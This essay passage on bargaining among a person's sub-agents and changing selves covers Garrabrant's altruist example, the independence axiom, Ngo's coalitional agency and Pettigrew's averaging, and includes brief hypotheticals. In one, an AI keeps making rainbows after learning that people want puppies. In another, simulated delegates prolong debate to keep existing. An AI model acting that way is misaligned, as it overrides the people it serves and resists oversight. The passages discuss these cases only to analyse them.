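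A desire's representative can't share that confidence, because a desire isn't a claim that could turn out to be true. The doctor might discover that she has little talent or would be lonely in a studio. The representative of her wish to paint would then risk losing hours if she learned more, and it has nothing to gain that would make up for that risk. A friend who wanted to know what the doctor would choose if she were better informed would have to inform her over that representative's objection.

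## The altruist who also wants to play: bargaining over time and effort

Even if a person knew how much say each of her desires should have, she would still need to know what each desire was about. This makes a large difference in an example the mathematician Scott Garrabrant published in 2022, in which two-thirds of a woman wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. Garrabrant assumes these weights, so he avoids the trouble the doctor had in dividing her week between medicine and painting.

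The woman's efforts might do a great deal of good or hardly any, depending on her situation. If she worked hard where work achieves a lot and played where it achieves little, she could satisfy both wishes better than if she spent two-thirds of her time improving the world and the rest on games in every situation.

### One wish to play, or five

Garrabrant imagines five equally likely situations, in which her effort is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of her time that she would spend on saving the world in situation *i*. If both wishes get nothing without an agreement, the weighted Nash solution maximises

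(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅)² × (5 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ − *p*₃ − *p*₄ − *p*₅)

The first bracket is the good she does, squared because her altruism has twice the weight. The second is the time she has left for games. The solution is for her to play all the time in situations 1 and 2 and work all the time in the other three. This gives the altruistic part 12 and the playful part 2. If she worked two-thirds of the time in every situation, they would get 10 and 1⅔ respectively, so the solution gives each part 20% more.

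Garrabrant thinks this model misrepresents the woman's wish to play. In situation 5 she never plays, and in return she would have played all day in situation 1. Her altruism can accept this trade because it may care equally about good done in any situation. But the part of her that wants to play wants to do so in the situation she is actually in. Garrabrant thinks that if she could consult this part before she knew her situation, it would accept less total playing time to have it spread evenly across situations.

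He therefore replaces the single wish to play with five sub-agents, each of which cares about only one situation. They share the original third, so each has a weight of 1/15. After clearing the fractions from the exponents, the product to maximise is

(*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅)¹⁰ × (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

The answer is now *p*ᵢ = (*i* − 1)/*i*. To prove this, let *A* be the first bracket, and multiply the five other factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which doesn't change where the maximum is. The product then has fifteen factors, consisting of ten copies of *A* and one factor of 10*i*(1 − *p*ᵢ) for each situation. These always add up to 150, because whatever *p*ᵢ adds to the ten copies of *A*, it subtracts from the other factors. Fifteen non-negative numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each should be 10. Setting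 10*i*(1 − *p*ᵢ) equal to 10 gives the answer, and *A* is then also 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

A third possibility is that her altruism is local too, so she cares only about the good she can do in the situation she is in. The same method applies, with a separate bargain for each situation.

| What the wishes concern | Share of time spent on the world in situations 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Both concern every situation | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% |
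| Altruism concerns every situation, play only the actual one | 0%, 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% |
| Both concern only the actual situation | 67% in each |

Altruism has two-thirds of the weight in every row. Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions didn't change the uncertain donor's decision, because all ten agreed about her options. The five wishes to play disagree, because an hour of games in situation 1 satisfies only one of them. So a modeller who knows the weights still can't say what the woman should do in situation 5 without knowing which situations each wish covers, and her behaviour in the one situation she is in may not reveal that.

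The second row also depends on the assumption that everyone gets nothing without an agreement. Suppose instead that, without one, she would work two-thirds of the time in every situation. A single wish to play would still agree to the plan in the first row, because its total would rise from 1⅔ to 2. But with five local wishes, the ones in situations 4 and 5 would refuse any extra work. The altruistic part would then lose by allowing more play anywhere else. No deal could benefit them all, so she would stay at two-thirds.

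### When some situations matter far more than others

The percentages in the second row depend heavily on the numbers 1 to 5, though they look like a sensible work-life balance. In *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality*, Neyman (2022) solved the model for any spread of values. If effort is worth *f* in her situation, she should give the world a share 1 − *c*/*f* of her time, or none if that is negative. The threshold *c* depends on the whole range of situations and is 1 in Garrabrant's example.

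If a woman's altruistic side has two-thirds of the weight, she should play all the time when her effort is worth no more than a third of the average. She should work between half and two-thirds of the time when it is worth the average, and at least 99% of the time when it is worth fifty times the average. Neyman thinks people's opportunities to do good are very uneven, in which case the bargain would have almost every version of her either playing all day or working nearly all day. The average is the mean, which a few extreme situations can dominate, so she might be better placed than 99.999% of her possible selves and still be below it.

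He tries to restore some balance between altruism and play by pointing out that she doesn't know how her opportunities compare with the average. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that they are well above average, perhaps she should spend about 70% of her time helping the world. He calls this step hand-waving and isn't sure he accepts it. It also makes her guesses about her situation parties to the bargain, alongside her wishes.

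A reader asked Neyman how she could be confident that her counterparts in other situations would do their share. He agreed that people can bargain only with parties they expect to keep the agreement, and suggested giving her other selves less weight the less likely they are to keep it. This problem is harder than that of someone trying to keep a resolution. When Ainslie's smoker lights a cigarette, she at least damages her confidence in later selves who will exist. If the woman in situation 5 skips her extra work, the version of her who would have played all day in situation 1 loses nothing. Garrabrant allows that there might be an argument for more play than his solution gives, since the parts of her in other situations aren't there to enforce their terms.

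### Fairness towards what might have happened

If situation 5 were the only one, the woman would work two-thirds of the time, but when the bargain includes the other four, she works four-fifths of the time. What she should do in situation 5 therefore depends on situations she isn't in. This violates the independence axiom, as did James's preference for a coin toss. In its general form, the axiom requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer "C with some probability, otherwise A" to "C with the same probability, otherwise B", whatever C is. Garrabrant argues that rationality does not require following the axiom.

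He illustrates this with a married couple, whom he treats as one agent with two sets of preferences. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California that he would love. These utilities are invented, but they fit the story:

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 |
| California | 10 | 2 |

With only Atlanta and Boston available, the product is 3 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so they choose Boston. Now suppose they will go to California if the offer comes and must decide what to do if it doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected utilities are 8.2 for Bob and 2.2 for Alice, a product of 18.0. With Boston, they are 8.8 and 2, a product of 17.6. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does so well in the most likely case, California, that Alice should get her preference if the offer doesn't come.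 Garrabrant sees nothing irrational in this and thinks one person can reasonably treat her own competing preferences the same way.

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* quotes a comment in which he makes a more general argument. As far as he knows, every argument for maximising expected utility assumes that when people observe something, they stop caring about the possible worlds in which they would have observed something else. An agent who keeps caring about those worlds will judge a plan as a whole, including the parts that turn out not to apply, so Bob's chance of California still counts in Alice's favour after the job has fallen through.

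The usual objection is that such a couple can be exploited. A trader could charge them a penny to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, wait until the job fell through, and charge them another to change it back. *On The Independence Axiom* answers with a result from the economist Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that the axiom follows from requiring people to carry out their plans and to consider, at each step, only what can still happen. The trader makes money only if the couple abandon their plan, so they can drop the second requirement, stick to their plan and refuse to switch back. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

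In a comment on the essay, Elliott Thornley recalls a dilemma that Gustafsson raised for resolute choosers. Either they act against their preferences when the time comes, which seems irrational, or they have changed their preferences, which doesn't defend the original ones. Garrabrant answers that the couple don't want to switch. They still think Atlanta is fair and are happy to go. That is believable of two people who remember what they agreed and why, but less so of the woman in situation 5. Her wish to play has to give way, and by assumption that wish doesn't extend to the games she would have enjoyed elsewhere.

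Other critics say the couple never violated the axiom. Moving to Atlanta after missing out on a job in California could count as a different outcome from moving there when there was never a California job. If the couple value the two outcomes differently, they can prefer Atlanta in one case and Boston in the other and still maximise expected utility. Thornley makes a similar point about people who pay extra for certainty. If they would be especially disappointed to win nothing when a prize was nearly certain, winning nothing and being disappointed is a different outcome from winning nothing without that disappointment.

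*On The Independence Axiom* replies that this defence makes the axiom impossible to violate. Any pattern of choices would satisfy it under a rich enough description of the outcomes, so no one could use it to show that a choice was irrational. The reply is less effective against Thornley, because disappointment is a real feeling that people have reason to avoid. It works better against the redescription of Alice and Bob. With the utilities above, a 10% chance of the job would have left Boston as their fallback. The outcome must therefore include how likely the offer had been as well as the fact that none came, although neither of them cares about that likelihood for its own sake. An axiom that allows this rules out very little, and a friend who wanted to know what the couple wanted would have to ask about the odds whether or not she accepted the axiom.

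Caring about other possible worlds can also go too far. *Geometric UDT* describes an AI that is unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies, gives each hypothesis even odds, and will learn the answer within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where it is true, the AI does best to wait and make what people value, for an average of 95. But if each hypothesis also counts rainbows or puppies in the other world, always making rainbows averages 100, so the AI would make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

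The proposed remedy is a Nash bargain between the hypotheses, with the disagreement point set at what each would get if the AI acted on what it learned. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the bargain rules it out. The resulting policy maximises expected utility under some set of weights, so the remedy doesn't require giving up the independence axiom.

This way of keeping the axiom gives the woman with five local wishes no reason to prefer Garrabrant's plan to any other. Under the weights that fit her solution, play in situation *i* is worth *i* units, the same as work there, so her weighted total is 15 whatever she does.

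### Coalitions and their members

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used this kind of indifference in a broader argument in 2025. He wanted a theory of agency that applied equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. By Harsanyi's theorem, if several expected-utility maximisers merge into a single expected-utility maximiser, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Depending on the weights, their merged agent will give Alice all the cake, give Bob all of it, or not care who gets it. They could toss a coin for the cake, but a merged agent that preferred the toss to both of its results would violate the independence axiom, and the loser would be tempted to back out.

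Ngo concludes that the merged agent cannot respect its members' separate interests. He proposes that the members agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest, as when one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. Honesty matters because a member can gain by misreporting what it wants. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants more time for games can raise her total play from 2 to about 2.3 by believing that her wish to play is purely local.

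A defender of the weighted sum can reply that Ngo's cake example is unfair. If Alice values cake in proportion to the amount, she should welcome an even chance of slightly more than twice her share. She and Bob would each expect to gain by agreeing in advance to give all the cake to whoever turned out to be cheaper to supply. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but answers that real ones would lie about their costs, and that whoever learned they were getting no cake would want to leave. His argument therefore supports separate representation only where the members can't fully trust one another, and it is unclear how far that applies to one person's wishes. In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, he wrote that inner conflict in people is hard to describe without crediting their sub-agents with some awareness of their situation. He found the same assumption plausible for parts of an AI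 as complex as a broad worldview but less so for simpler parts, and a wish to play video games is presumably fairly simple.

Much of the positive theory is still conjecture. Ngo suggests that sub-agents might settle their predictions through a betting market, their plans by auction and their values by a vote. He hopes to show that ideal bargainers would often choose something like this arrangement, but he hasn't proved it, and he calls the work vague and tentative. A simple chess program has a goal but no bargaining parts, so it is a counterexample to the strongest version of the view, that every agent is a coalition.

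Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove some related results in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and treat the logarithm of each probability as that outcome's utility. They combine agents by taking a weighted geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. An agent benefits from being combined if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

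If there are only two outcomes, such as working and playing, two members with different probabilities can't both benefit. The combined probability lies between theirs, so if they favour different outcomes, both lose, and if they favour the same one, the member that favours it more strongly loses. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose two equally weighted motives both give 80% to an evening with friends. One gives 19% to games and 1% to work, and the other does the reverse. Their combined probabilities are about 90% for friends and 5% for each of the others, which both motives prefer to their original probabilities. But Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member, and that a member can gain from joining a coalition while one of its own parts loses. The same happens in Garrabrant's first solution, where the wish to play gains overall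 but the woman in situation 5 never plays.

These theorems describe agents that combine in one particular way. They don't cover lying, bargaining over procedures or members who leave, so Ngo's main conjecture remains open. Lee and colleagues designed the model for neural networks, and they say its parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network.

Their result about dividing agents is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to discover a person's sub-agents by watching her. In their model, any agent that gives every outcome some chance can be divided into any number of different sub-agents that combine to produce exactly the same probabilities. If people resemble the model, a friend could know exactly how likely the woman was to work or play on any given evening and still not know which sub-agents were bargaining, or whether she had more than one.

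## The person whose values will change: a parliament or an average of possible selves

A woman deciding whether to have a child can name at least two of the sub-agents involved: the woman she is now, who likes to spend her free time with friends, and the mother she would become, who would probably put the child first. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt, partly because he had seen this change in people he knew. They liked their friends as much as before, but they now valued time with the child more. The woman may stay childless if she goes by her present values, but become a mother if she goes by the values she would come to have. The mother will exist only if the woman has the child, whereas the smoker's evening self will exist whatever the smoker does at breakfast.

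Some people expect their values to change and try to stop the change from having any effect. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he tells her he releases her from the promise.

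Parfit compares this with asking a friend never to give you cigarettes. The friend can ignore your later pleas because addiction clouds judgment. But nothing clouds the nobleman's judgment, and most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. The wife can keep her promise only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made it to somebody else. Parfit's view of personal identity allows for this, because he thinks that being the same person over time involves psychological connections, which can weaken. If few remain, the wife may feel bound to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Similarly, once a friend has died, nobody can release us from a promise we made him to help his children.

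That reasoning also weakens the young man's position. If the man who inherits the estates is somebody else, the young man has given away another person's land. Parfit himself finds it plausible that someone who makes a promise on behalf of all his later selves binds only his present one. Dividing the nobleman in two explains why his wife feels torn, but she still has to decide which of them to obey.

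### Too many ideal advisors

We could try to settle such cases by asking what the person would want if she knew everything relevant. Several philosophers have defined a person's good in roughly this way, though they usually ask what a fully informed version of her would advise her to do, because that version's own wants may differ from what is good for her. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up the times, but her fully informed version already knows them and has no wish to look them up. Philosophers call these ideal-advisor theories, and Yudkowsky's account of one person's extrapolated volition closely resembles them.

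In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that defining a person's good by her fully informed preferences is "unworkable". The first of his four main objections, "too many voices", matters most for a divided person. Her values change over her life, so if we fully informed her at 30 and at 45, we may get two advisors who know the same facts but disagree. Listening to only one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires deciding how much each counts. Nobody has shown that full information would make them agree.

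Even a single choice can produce this conflict. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had. Even if she foresees both outcomes, she may not know which future self's regret to avoid.

Two of Sobel's other objections concern how an advisor could learn what each possible life is like. He holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may bias her experience of another. The advisor would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside many others may be quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the advisor insane, and an advisor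 who could withstand it might be too unlike the original person to speak for her. The last objection is that an advisor used to perfection might conclude that the real person would be better off dead, much as we might despair at the thought of living with severe brain damage.

The philosopher Connie Rosati had related doubts, including that a person may not care what her advisor wants for her (summarised in a review by Norlin, 1995). Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor can fully understand their discomfort only by empathising with them, and may then want her to be kinder. If the woman lacks empathy, this wish may move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-loving self would move someone who hates chocolate.

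Rosati also doubted that such an advisor could exist. Someone can taste licorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because neither changes her tastes. But an advisor able to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness would have to be so adaptable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard such an advisor is to imagine. He suggests limiting its information to what the person herself can know. That would suit the tactless woman, but it would help the prospective mother less, because she may be unable to know beforehand what loving her own child is like.

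Sobel still defended informed desires. In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer informed desires to actual ones. We replace a watch's battery because the right time doesn't depend on the watch, but if desires make things good, there is no independent fact for information to help them track. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like, as cleansing the palate between samples helps someone discover her favourite ice cream. This is a good reason to inform a person whose tastes will stay the same. But parenthood would change the woman's tastes as well as her life, so she can't compare the options neutrally however much she learns.

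### A parliament of possible selves

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson proposed a way to extrapolate one person's volition that avoids most of Sobel's objections. They would first simulate many versions of her, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. One might start from the woman at 25 and have three children, and another might start at 35 and emigrate. Some of these versions would then get seats in a parliament, where they would vote on the choices before her and trade support. This differs from the moral parliament, whose delegates represented theories.

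Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that their method has to meet a lower standard than an ideal-advisor theory. Such a theory defines a person's good, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case, while their method for finding out what she values only has to be reasonably accurate. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided.

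The amnesia objections no longer apply, because each delegate lives only one life. But this also means that no delegate can compare her life with all the others. One who never had children may underrate parenthood, and one who did may have forgotten how much she enjoyed her freedom. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that their parliament may still face the last objection, about the advisor who thinks the real person would be better off dead.

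Proponents of the parliament think it answers the objection about too many voices, since voting and trading combine the voices into one. But Sobel complained that nobody knew how to trade one voice off against another, and the proposal doesn't specify a voting rule or what happens if the delegates deadlock. One reader asked why a parliament should be an acceptable way to compare the welfare of one person's selves when it isn't accepted as a final way to compare the welfare of different people.

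The method for filling the seats could also decide the result. Suppose the modeller runs 100 simulations in which the woman has a child and 50 in which she doesn't, and draws the delegates at random. Mothers will hold about two-thirds of the seats because the modeller ran more simulations of them. Weighting each path by its probability wouldn't fix this, because the probability that she has a child depends on the decision she wants the parliament to make.

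Muehlhauser and Williamson worried about the seats for a different reason. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". The modeller could exclude delegates who suffer from delusions. It is harder to know what to do with one who has given up her friends and work to live as a hermit and says she has never been happier. The present woman may find this self deranged. But if her horror were enough to exclude a delegate, she would have a veto over any self who had changed a great deal, possibly including the mother. (Muehlhauser and Williamson also worried that accurate simulations might themselves be beings to whom we have moral obligations.)

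Commenting on the proposal, Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model yet for handling conflicting extrapolations. He thought the only limit on the number of voices was how many the available hardware could model. More hardware would give a better sample of her possible selves, but it wouldn't determine how many seats each kind should have.

Yudkowsky had a more detailed answer to the worry that the advisor would rather the woman were dead. People typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, so an advisor used to perfection would see an ordinary life as an enormous loss. Judging outcomes by their distance from one's own position also leads people into circular preferences, and Yudkowsky argued that any extrapolation would have to remove this habit. The advisor could then see that the woman would experience improvements in her life as large gains. This is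 a good reply to Sobel, who feared the advisor would judge by comparison with itself, but it requires the modeller to treat one of the woman's ordinary ways of judging things as an error.

Another reader doubted that the delegates would act in the original woman's interests. They might prolong the debate to keep existing, or recommend whichever life would make her most like themselves. They might even decide that she was unrelated to them and make her life as amusing as possible. A designer could stipulate that every delegate cares only about the woman's good, but the delegates disagree about what that is. An observer couldn't tell whether a delegate who was a mother recommended motherhood entirely for the woman's sake or because she wanted to see more people like herself.

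### Averaging over a lifetime

In Pettigrew's method, the woman decides on behalf of all her selves by averaging how much they value each outcome, so she doesn't need to simulate delegates. His shorter account, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), treats a person as a collective in which the current self holds power for a while and then hands it on. She owes something to her future selves because her decisions affect them, and she may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is.

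The value of a life *s* to the whole collective is

*U*(*s*) = α₁*U*₁(*s*) + α₂*U*₂(*s*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*s*)

Here *s* is one complete way her life might go, including the changes in her values. *U*ᵢ(*s*) is the value her self at time *i* in that life places on the whole life, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure which life will follow from a decision, she compares the expected values of her options.

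She uses her present beliefs for the probabilities. Pettigrew argues that none of her selves can complain about this, since they all want true beliefs and she has taken their evidence into account as best she can. But they could complain if she used only her present values.

His figures for a woman called Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and working in conservation, fit the decision about a child equally well. Suppose the woman deciding whether to have a child now values a childless life at 5 and a life with a child at 3. If she stays childless, her values won't change, but if she has a child, she will come to value that life at 10. For simplicity, her past selves get no weight.

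| | Childless life | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her present self | 5 | 3 |
| Value to the later self in that life | 5 | 10 |
| Average with 80% of the weight on the present self | 5 | 4.4 |
| Average with 50% of the weight on the present self | 5 | 6.5 |

She should have the child if her present self has less than five-sevenths (about 71%) of the weight. On Pettigrew's account, she has duties to her other selves that forbid ignoring them but don't fix their exact weights. Two women with the same values and prospects could therefore rationally make opposite choices.

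The table leaves out what the mother would think of the childless life, because in that life she never exists. Suppose she would value it at 1, as Aneri's future police self values conservation work. If her opinion counted in both columns and the present self had 80% of the weight, the childless life would be worth 4.2 and the life with a child 4.4, which would reverse the decision. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament may well include delegates from lives the woman will never lead, so it could reach a different decision from Pettigrew's average even if everybody agreed about the weights.

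Pettigrew bases his argument for averaging on what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, under which a collective judgment should be no further than necessary from the judgments it combines. Suppose we plot each self's values as a point, with the childless life on one axis and the life with a child on the other. The present woman is at (5, 3) and the mother at (1, 10). A proposed compromise at (1, 3) is 4 units from the present woman and 7 from the mother. The point (4, 4.75), a weighted average with three-quarters of the weight on the present woman, is closer to both, at about 2 and 6 units.

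In general, for any compromise that isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every self. Moving away from a weighted average always takes the compromise further from at least one self. The proof assumes straight-line distance, which Pettigrew derives from five conditions on how to measure disagreement. The argument supports averaging but not any particular weights, since giving all the weight to one self also counts as a weighted average.

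A more serious difficulty is that an option can score well by producing a self who values it highly. Suppose the woman now values a life on heroin at −10, but would value it at 21 as an addict. With equal weights, the average is 5.5, which is higher than the 5 for her childless life. In his comments on the parliament, Yudkowsky said that an addicted version of himself would think heroin a great idea, and that he didn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. He proposed judging future experiences by a person's present values, including how much she now cares about satisfying the new desires she would have. The woman would then decide whether to have a child using the values of someone who has never had one.

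Pettigrew's formula allows different weights in different lives, so it could give the addict very little weight and the mother a lot. But we would need a reason for treating them differently, and the formula doesn't contain one. It isn't enough to say that drugs distort judgment. In another of his examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40, but the danger will have passed in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy one she could have had. Her gladness would be sincere and clear-headed, but it seems a poor reason not to wait, because, like Captain Ahab's thanks to the sailors in Schelling's example, it comes from someone the decision has changed.

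### One scale for two selves

The average makes sense only if a utility of 5 means the same for one self as for another. The Nash solution doesn't need this comparison. The examples in earlier sections that added utilities needed only a common unit, but Pettigrew's rule also needs a common zero.

Subtracting 6 from every value the mother assigns leaves her preferences and the differences between her values unchanged, but it lowers her 10 for the life with a child to 4. The average for that life then lies between 3 and 4 whatever the weights, so the childless life always has the higher average. The subtraction changes only one of the two averages because the mother exists in only one of the lives. If the same selves existed in both, it would change both averages equally and leave their ranking the same.

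Pettigrew considers several ways to put the selves on a common scale. Harsanyi suggested that we imagine being in each person's position and ask which we would prefer. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't do this for experiences as transformative as parenthood. Another proposal gives each self's worst outcome a 0 and its best a 1. This implies that the worst outcome the childless woman can imagine is exactly as bad for her as the worst outcome a mother can imagine is for the mother. Oddly, someone could also raise the value of a lemon ice cream just by thinking up a more horrible form of torture.

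A third idea is to look for things that both selves value equally. Aneri may care about chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as she did before. But the formula applies to complete lives, which include her career, and she no longer values a complete life with chocolate ice cream as she did. At most, the ice cream adds the same amount of value for both selves, which gives them a common unit but not a common zero.

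Pettigrew therefore asks a later self to compare differences. Looking back, the mother might judge that the value she places on life with her child has risen by as much as the gap she once saw between a job she loved and a job she hated. If that gap was 7 on her old scale, and she valued life with a child at 3, she now values it at 10 on that scale. A second such judgment, about a different outcome, is enough to fix the zero and the unit.

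This seems reasonable to ask of someone who remembers her old life well. But the woman has to decide before the mother exists, so she can only guess what the mother would say. Her guess matters a good deal because, with equal weights, the childless life wins if the mother's value is below 7.

### Informing the selves first or last

A modeller extrapolating the volition of a person with several selves can inform the selves and then combine their wishes, or combine their wishes and then add the information. The two orders can give different results.

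Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who can either stay at home, which is worth 0 to each, or see a film called *Washington*. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Maura is 75% confident that it is the biography, while Noni is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each therefore expects a value of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and they agree to go. If they learn which film it is before they decide, it will be worth −5 to one of them, who will refuse, so they will stay at home. Averaging gives the same two answers, since their expected values average 1 but their values for either actual film average −1.

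Informing them first seems right here, because they agree only while their beliefs about the film conflict. Pettigrew's rule does much the same. It requires the decision-maker to describe outcomes in enough detail that no further detail would change how much any self values them. She then averages the selves' values for each outcome before considering how likely the outcomes are.

Now suppose both think the two films equally likely, and the film is worth 5 to the one who likes it and −3 to the other. Each again expects a gain of 1, so they agree to go. This time they are sharing a risk, as people do when they buy insurance, and their agreement involves no mistake. If they learn which film it is before they bargain, the one who would dislike it refuses, and both lose the chance of a deal that each had reason to want.

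| What Maura and Noni believe | Bargain first | Inform first, then bargain | Inform first, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite things about the film | Go | Stay at home | Stay at home |
| That both films are equally likely | Go | Stay at home | Go |

When the parties share the same beliefs, averaging recommends going whatever the order, because the values for each actual film also average 1. The outcome of bargaining still depends on the order, because a party who knows she will lose can refuse.

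Muehlhauser and Williamson's delegates have already lived out their lives when they meet, so they bargain knowing how those lives turned out. A delegate who knows that she never had children has no reason to accept a plan that helps mothers at her expense, though the woman at 25 might have welcomed it before she knew whether she would have children. The delegates could honour the agreement that the younger woman would have made, as Alice and Bob honour theirs when they move to Atlanta. The modeller would then have to decide how much the younger woman knew, and the condition "if she knew more" doesn't specify when the learning should stop.

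### The authority of an imagined self

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the result of any such procedure binds the person it is about. An idealisation has to produce a goal from a person's tangle of wishes, habits and intuitions, and different procedures may produce different goals. A machine, by contrast, might have its goal written down inside it, so that an engineer could add knowledge without changing the goal.

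Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons he can't understand, and warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or it may have gone badly wrong. Carlsmith would share its opinion if he went through the process that created it, but he would also share the opinions of a brainwashed self if somebody brainwashed him.

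To tell the two apart, he needs a way to choose the right procedure. If nothing is valuable independently of what people care about, no outside standard can identify it. He could rely on his present attitudes, but they may conflict about procedures too. Or he could ask which procedure his idealised self would endorse, but he points out that almost any process can produce someone who approves of it. His example is a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or error of logic. An altruist who read it would think it had helped him see the truth, though beforehand he might reasonably have regarded it as a kind of brainwashing.

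Carlsmith concludes that these imagined selves are only candidate advisors, and that a person has to decide how far to trust them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary.

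He still thinks imagined selves can be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so he can safely regard such a life as a mistake. A parliament of possible selves could help in the same way when nearly all the delegates reject something. It would help much less with parenthood, where the delegates who had children would probably disagree with many of those who didn't.

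If Carlsmith is right, the woman partly decides the weights in Pettigrew's average. After talking to parents and thinking about what kind of life she admires, she might choose to give half the weight to the mother she would become. A friend who wanted to serve her could then ask for her weights and calculate the average. He would be following her decision about how to treat her later self, and he couldn't have discovered the weights by simulating her.

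The nobleman's wife cannot get an answer so easily. As a young man, her husband gave his ideals authority over his later self, and in middle age he takes it back. Under Carlsmith's argument, she can ignore the men he might have become, but not the young socialist he was or the man now asking her to revoke the document, because both are actual.

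## Which bargaining rule and which disagreement point would be fair

The nobleman's wife can only revoke the document or leave it in force, but the smoker's friend can consider many ways for him to smoke less without quitting. If the friend doesn't want to take sides, she can look for a plan that is fair to both parts of the smoker. To find one by bargaining, she needs a bargaining rule and a disagreement point, and changing either can change the plan.

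Suppose one part of the smoker cares only about her health and the other only about the pleasure of smoking. They value three plans as follows:

| Plan | Health | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | 10 | 0 |
| Smoke only at weekends | 8 | 6 |
| Smoke freely | 0 | 10 |

She can also mix the plans, for instance by smoking only at weekends in some months and freely in others. A mixture is worth the average of its plans, weighted by the time she spends on each. From here on, (8, 6) means 8 for health and 6 for pleasure.

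### One smoker, four starting points

Here are the plans with the largest product of gains, which the Nash solution selects when the weights are equal, for four disagreement points:

| What happens without an agreement | Disagreement point | Nash solution | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part gets its worst result | (0, 0) | (8, 6) | Smokes only at weekends |
| A coin toss decides between quitting and smoking freely | (5, 5) | (7.5, 6.25) | Weekends only in 94% of months, freely in the rest |
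| She keeps her present habit | (1, 7) | (3.5, 8.25) | Weekends only in 44% of months, freely in the rest |
| Somebody locks her cigarettes away | (9, 0) | (9.5, 1.5) | Abstains in 75% of months, weekends only in the rest |

To check the third row, let *w* be the share of months in which she smokes only at weekends, and suppose she smokes freely in the others. Health then gets 8*w* and pleasure gets 10 − 4*w*, so their gains over the present habit are 8*w* − 1 and 3 − 4*w*. The product of these gains is zero when *w* is 1/8 or 3/4 and largest halfway between, at 7/16, where health gets 3.5 and pleasure gets 8.25. Plans that combine quitting with weekend smoking are ruled out because they give pleasure at most 6, which is less than the 7 it gets from the present habit.

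Her preferences are the same in every row, but health ends up with anything from 3.5 to 9.5.

### Four rules and their axioms

Economists have proposed several alternatives to the Nash solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each part the same fraction of the most it could gain. From (0, 0), each part could gain at most 10, and the largest fraction both can get is two-thirds. The equal-gains rule gives both parts the same number of units. The largest-sum rule maximises the total and ignores the disagreement point.

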